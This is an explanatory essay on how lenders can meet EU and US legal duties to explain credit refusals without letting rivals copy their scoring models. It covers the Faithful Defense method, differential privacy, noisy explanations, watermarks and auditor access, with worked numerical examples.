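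A small gradient isn't enough to make a model robust. If the lender halves all four of its parameters, the gradient of the score halves too, but every applicant gets the same decision as before and needs the same change to reverse it. Likewise, a network's gradients may be small and less useful to an attacker without the network being any more robust, which is called gradient masking. Testing with adversarial examples from other models, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did, helps to rule out gradient masking but doesn't replace testing with a strong white-box attack.

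Adversarially trained networks also tend to have clearer gradients. Tsipras and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise when displayed as an image, while an adversarially trained network's gradient follows edges and other visible features. This is probably because adversarial training discourages the network from using faint patterns that people don't notice and an attacker could easily alter.

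Etmann and colleagues (2019) later qualified the connection in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measured how closely the gradient matched the image and showed that this match increases with distance from the decision boundary in linear models, but that the relationship is weaker in neural networks. A clear gradient also explains only how the model behaves near one input, so it doesn't make a large network interpretable in the way the lender's formula is.

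Clearer gradients might still help auditors, since gradient methods were the most useful white-box tools in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment used language models without this kind of training, so it doesn't show whether robust models are easier to audit.

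## Can a model give the reasons the law requires without giving itself away?

European and American law both require lenders to give some kind of explanation when they refuse credit, but neither requires them to publish their models' parameters. A lender therefore has some choice about how much of its model each explanation reveals.

### What lenders have to disclose

According to the law firm Cobalt, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A software company that sold the lender its model would have to supply instructions covering the model's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable,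 how to interpret its scores. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant because of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask the lender to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

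These articles start to apply on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed Articles 13 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not postpone Article 86, which on a literal reading has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

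Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

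An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because she might not understand it, and a detailed description of every step would not be enough either. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

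A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A court could still order a company to reveal more of its model to a particular person, but that is different from publishing it.

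In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit the right to specific reasons, which lenders state in an adverse-action notice. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It has to give reasons such as high debt or a short time in the job. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that using a complex algorithm does not diminish this right. Chopra left the bureau in 2025, and his successors can withdraw its guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and its regulation.

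| Legal basis | Who gets the information | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions, including how to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR | The person affected by an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | Specific reasons |

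In the American notice, the lender could tell the applicant with income 1, debt 0.5 and average job tenure that debt was too high. In a European explanation, it might add that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been about 0.17 lower. Such a counterfactual, if exact, can be enough on its own to copy a linear model. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested is therefore among the most useful to a rival, unless the lender rounds the figure or limits who can request it.

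### True reasons with extra conditions

Zhong, Chen and Rudin worry that lenders will keep using opaque models with unfaithful explanations if faithful explanations make interpretable models too easy to copy. Their method, Faithful Defense, gives reasons that are true but narrower than the model's real rule.

The method works on models made of rules, each a list of conditions. The lender refuses anyone who meets every condition in at least one rule. Suppose one rule is "income under 5K". If the lender quotes this rule to a refused applicant, a rival learns that the lender refuses everyone with an income under 5K. If the applicant is 19, the lender can instead give the reason "income under 5K and age 20 or under". The lender does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the rival learns nothing about older applicants with low incomes.

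Zhong, Chen and Rudin defend the extra condition by noting that the lender could split its rule in two, one for low-income applicants aged 20 or under and one for low-income applicants over 20. The new model would make the same decisions, and the lender would be quoting one of its rules in full. They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met, whatever else it contains. It doesn't have to mention other rules the applicant met, but the lender should say that there may be other reasons.

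The lender chooses the extra conditions so that the reason covers as few people as possible. In symbols, it picks a set A to

minimise the number of training records that meet every condition in R and A, with A containing at most l conditions

where R is the rule the applicant met, A contains only other conditions that are true of the applicant, and l limits the length of the explanation.

Suppose 100 people in the training data had incomes under 5K, and the 19-year-old applicant also rents a home and has savings under 5K. The lender might find these numbers:

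| Conditions added to "income under 5K" | Training records that still match |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Age 20 or under | 40 |
| Savings under 5K | 50 |
| Renting | 60 |
| Age 20 or under, savings under 5K | 35 |
| Savings under 5K, renting | 30 |
| Age 20 or under, renting | 15 |

If the lender has room for two extra conditions, it should add age and renting. Savings alone would exclude more people than renting alone, but most of those people are over 20, so the age condition already excludes them.

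The lender is looking for a few conditions that together exclude as many records as possible, which mathematicians call a maximum coverage problem. No known method solves every case quickly. A simple shortcut is to repeatedly add whichever condition excludes the most remaining records. This always excludes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many records as the best choice would. In the table, it finds the best pair. Zhong, Chen and Rudin used both this shortcut and a solver that looks for the exact optimum. The shortcut usually took less than a tenth of a second per explanation, and the solver generally took longer.

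If a new applicant fits a reason the lender has already given to someone else, the lender repeats that reason, which reveals nothing new. If fewer than l conditions are enough to exclude as many records as possible, two of the three versions of the method add random conditions that are true of the applicant until there are l. These random conditions may hide something about people who are not in the training data.

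The lender's four-parameter formula has no such rules, but the lender could group each feature into a few ranges and list the combinations of ranges that lead to a refusal. Zhong, Chen and Rudin describe this conversion for additive models, which they say are the most common type in financial risk scoring. Each rule may then need a condition for every feature, so the reason could already be long even if the lender adds nothing to it.

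### How well it resists copying

Zhong, Chen and Rudin tested the method on three credit data sets, using up to three extra conditions in the main experiments. They first trained a rule-based model on each set. These models were about as accurate as random forests, which are much harder to read:

| Data | Records | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of random forest | False positives with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
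| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 15.71% |
| Loan approvals | 480 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 3.33% |

The last column tests faithfulness by showing what share of the people who should not be refused nevertheless fit a reason given for refusing someone else. For LIME on the FICO data, this was almost one in five. For Faithful Defense it was zero on all three data sets, as it had to be, because anyone who meets all the conditions in a narrowed reason also meets the original rule and so must be refused by the model. Quoting the whole rule, or adding random conditions to it, also scored zero.

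The more informative test measured whether narrowed reasons made the model harder to copy. The attacker could submit 2,000 invented applicants and knew how each feature was distributed, but not how the features were related. One query strategy picked random applicants who fitted no earlier reason, another used active learning, and a third moved the features that appeared most often in earlier reasons just past their stated limits. The attacker then trained a copy on the replies and also used the collected reasons directly, predicting a refusal for anyone who fitted one.

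On the FICO and German data, copies usually matched the original less well when the lender used Faithful Defense than when it quoted whole rules or added random conditions. This was still true after 2,000 queries. Sometimes the attacker did hardly better than with no explanations. On the loan data, the advantage was less clear. Zhong, Chen and Rudin infer that their method works better on larger data sets, but three data sets are too few to establish that. The loan test set also had only 96 applicants, so each applicant changes the result by about one percentage point.

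LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after the first 1,000 queries. An attacker can rely on true reasons when copying the model, while LIME's explanations introduce errors into the copy. A lender could therefore make copying harder by giving worse explanations, which Zhong, Chen and Rudin want to avoid.

An attacker who knows how the defence works might do better than those in the experiment. If one person's reason is "income under 5K and age 20 or under" and another's is "income under 5K and renting", the attacker can guess that income alone is the rule. The attacker could then test the guess with a few queries describing older homeowners with low incomes. The third way of choosing queries comes close, because it counts which features recur, but none of the three builds a rule from the shared conditions and tests it.

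The attackers in the experiment could also get reasons for 2,000 invented applicants, whereas lenders only have to explain real decisions to real people. A rival who had to collect refusal letters from actual applicants would make much slower progress.

### Does a narrowed reason still help the applicant?

The 19-year-old can check whether the lender has the right income on file and can appeal if it doesn't. Zhong, Chen and Rudin also say their explanations could help applicants take legal action, contact the lender for more information or improve their situation.

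The last of these is doubtful. The reason mentions both income and age, and the applicant can't tell which one the lender's rule uses. An applicant who waits until turning 21 and applies again will get a second refusal, because the rule doesn't use age. Someone with a wrong date of birth on file might correct it for nothing. In their appendix, Zhong, Chen and Rudin acknowledge that the method isn't meant to show people how to get a different decision. They argue that such advice would reveal which features the model uses, that many applicants can't change their credit history or job, and that the law requires explanations but not advice.

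The European judgment weakens the legal part of this argument. It requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the decision used. Information about how to get a different result may be enough, but it is not required. "Income under 5K and age 20 or under" does not show people which data were used if the model does not use age. Splitting the rule in two does not help, because age would still not affect anyone's result.

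Age is also an awkward example for an American lender, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts discrimination by age. A notice that gives age as a reason could suggest discrimination where there was none. The lender could avoid this by choosing extra conditions only from features used somewhere in its model and leaving out protected characteristics. With fewer conditions to choose from, its reasons would usually reveal more about the model.

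Under the definition Zhong, Chen and Rudin use, the narrowed reason is faithful because it guarantees a refusal. In the ordinary sense of "faithful", only the part about income describes the model's reasoning. Their method is most defensible when the extra conditions don't distract the applicant from something they could change.

### Coarser answers and noisier explanations

Other defences protect different things, so a lender has to decide which attack worries it most. The simplest defence, giving less precise answers, does little for a small model. Suppose the lender rounds every probability to the nearest 10%. A rival submits an average applicant and three others, one with a unit more income, one with half a unit more debt and one with a unit more job tenure. The replies are 30%, 70%, 10% and 50%. The rival can use these to calculate weights of about 1.69 for income, −2.70 for debt and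 0.85 for job tenure, with a constant of −0.85, which are close to the right proportions. With more queries, the rival can find the exact points where the rounded probability changes and calculate the weights more accurately.

Making one kind of output less informative doesn't stop attacks that use another. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, alters a model's confidence scores but leaves its explanations unchanged. In experiments that Oksuz and colleagues review, attacks that used explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it.

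Adding noise to the explanations has had mixed results. In one study, attackers copied image classifiers without any training data, and perturbing the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. In another study, *DeepLeak*, clipping the explanations, partly masking them or adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The two results are compatible because a change that hides small differences between training records and other records can leave the model's overall behaviour visible.

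Attackers can also average out noise. The gradient of the lender's score is (2, −3, 1) for every applicant. If the lender adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number, the average of 100 replies has a typical error of only 0.05. Giving the same applicant the same noisy reply every time wouldn't prevent this, because the rival could invent 100 different applicants.

Noise strong enough to stop this would make the reasons unreliable. The refused applicant's Shapley values are 2 for income, −1.5 for debt and 0 for job tenure, so debt is the reason for the refusal. If the lender added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, it would give job tenure as the reason about one time in seven. A letter giving that reason would probably not describe the procedure the lender actually applied.

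### What differential privacy does and doesn't cover

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. A training method is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a person was in the training data by at most 2.7. An attacker who started at 50% could be at most 73% sure. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no protection on paper, although real attacks may do much worse than the limit.

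For neural networks, developers usually limit how far each record can move the parameters in a training step, then add random noise. The privacy guarantee also covers anything computed only from the finished model. An explanation computed this way therefore can't weaken the guarantee, as Patel and colleagues point out in work that Oksuz and colleagues review. But LIME and SHAP often need a separate set of reference records, which need their own protection.

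This kind of training doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. If the lender's trained model had parameters of 2.1, −2.8, 0.9 and −1.1, a rival could still recover them with four queries. The training also doesn't protect new applicants from attacks on their Shapley values, because their records were never in the training data.

Oksuz and colleagues report that practical noise settings reduced membership inference but could substantially worsen both the model's predictions and its explanations. Differentially private training can also move the decision boundary, which may leave applicants with less useful advice about what to change.

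A lender can apply differential privacy to the counterfactuals instead of the model. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the program that generates the counterfactuals. Copies trained on the private counterfactuals matched the original model less well, and their performance was closer to that of copies made without any counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals kept some of their value to users. This method helps only against attackers who rely on the lender's counterfactuals. Attackers can still use scores or compute explanations from the lender's ordinary answers.

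### Query limits and watermarks

A query limit works best when an attack needs many queries, so no useful limit would protect a model as small as the lender's. Monitoring has the same weakness, because a customer who asks for a few counterfactuals may look like an attacker. Requiring proof of identity makes it harder for attackers to divide their queries among several accounts, and a lender needs to check identities before lending anyway.

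Oksuz and colleagues recommend protecting stored explanation reports with ordinary security measures, such as encrypting them, restricting and recording access, and deleting them after a set time.

Watermarks help an owner prove copying after it has happened. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* proposes making small, hidden changes to counterfactuals so that a model trained on them picks up a pattern the owner can test for. The lender would have to query the suspected copy and then persuade a court or the rival to act. A rival who solved for the parameters from the lender's scores would not use the counterfactuals, so the copy would have no watermark. Watermarks also don't protect the privacy of applicants or of people in the training data.

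### Full access for a few people

The lender can also give applicants reasons while giving much more information to an authority that has to keep the model secret. Article 74 of the AI Act already lets the authorities that supervise high-risk systems get full access to the documentation and to the training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it when they no longer need it. For a bank, the authority will usually be its financial supervisor.

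| Defence | What it mainly protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs | The model | Small models, or attackers willing to send more queries |
| Noise on explanations | Training records, in some tests | Copying, and attackers who can average many replies |
| Differentially private training | Training records | Copying, and reports about new applicants |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model | Copying from scores or other explanations |
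| Faithful Defense | The model | Privacy, and applicants who want to know what to change |
| Query limits | The model | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Watermarks | The owner's ability to prove copying | Prevention, and copies made without the marked replies |
| Access for vetted auditors | The model, while allowing scrutiny | Leaks, and authorities without the time or skill to look |

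Vetted access would make Faithful Defense easier to trust. An auditor with the lender's rules could run a short program to check that every refusal letter lists all the conditions of a rule that the applicant met. They could also see which conditions the lender had added, and object if those misled people or hid the one thing an applicant could have changed.

Applicants can't make these checks themselves. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month. She knew something was wrong because the phone company had refused her. To verify a fuller explanation, the court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. Those scores belonged to other people, so under the Court of Justice's ruling they would go first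 to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.
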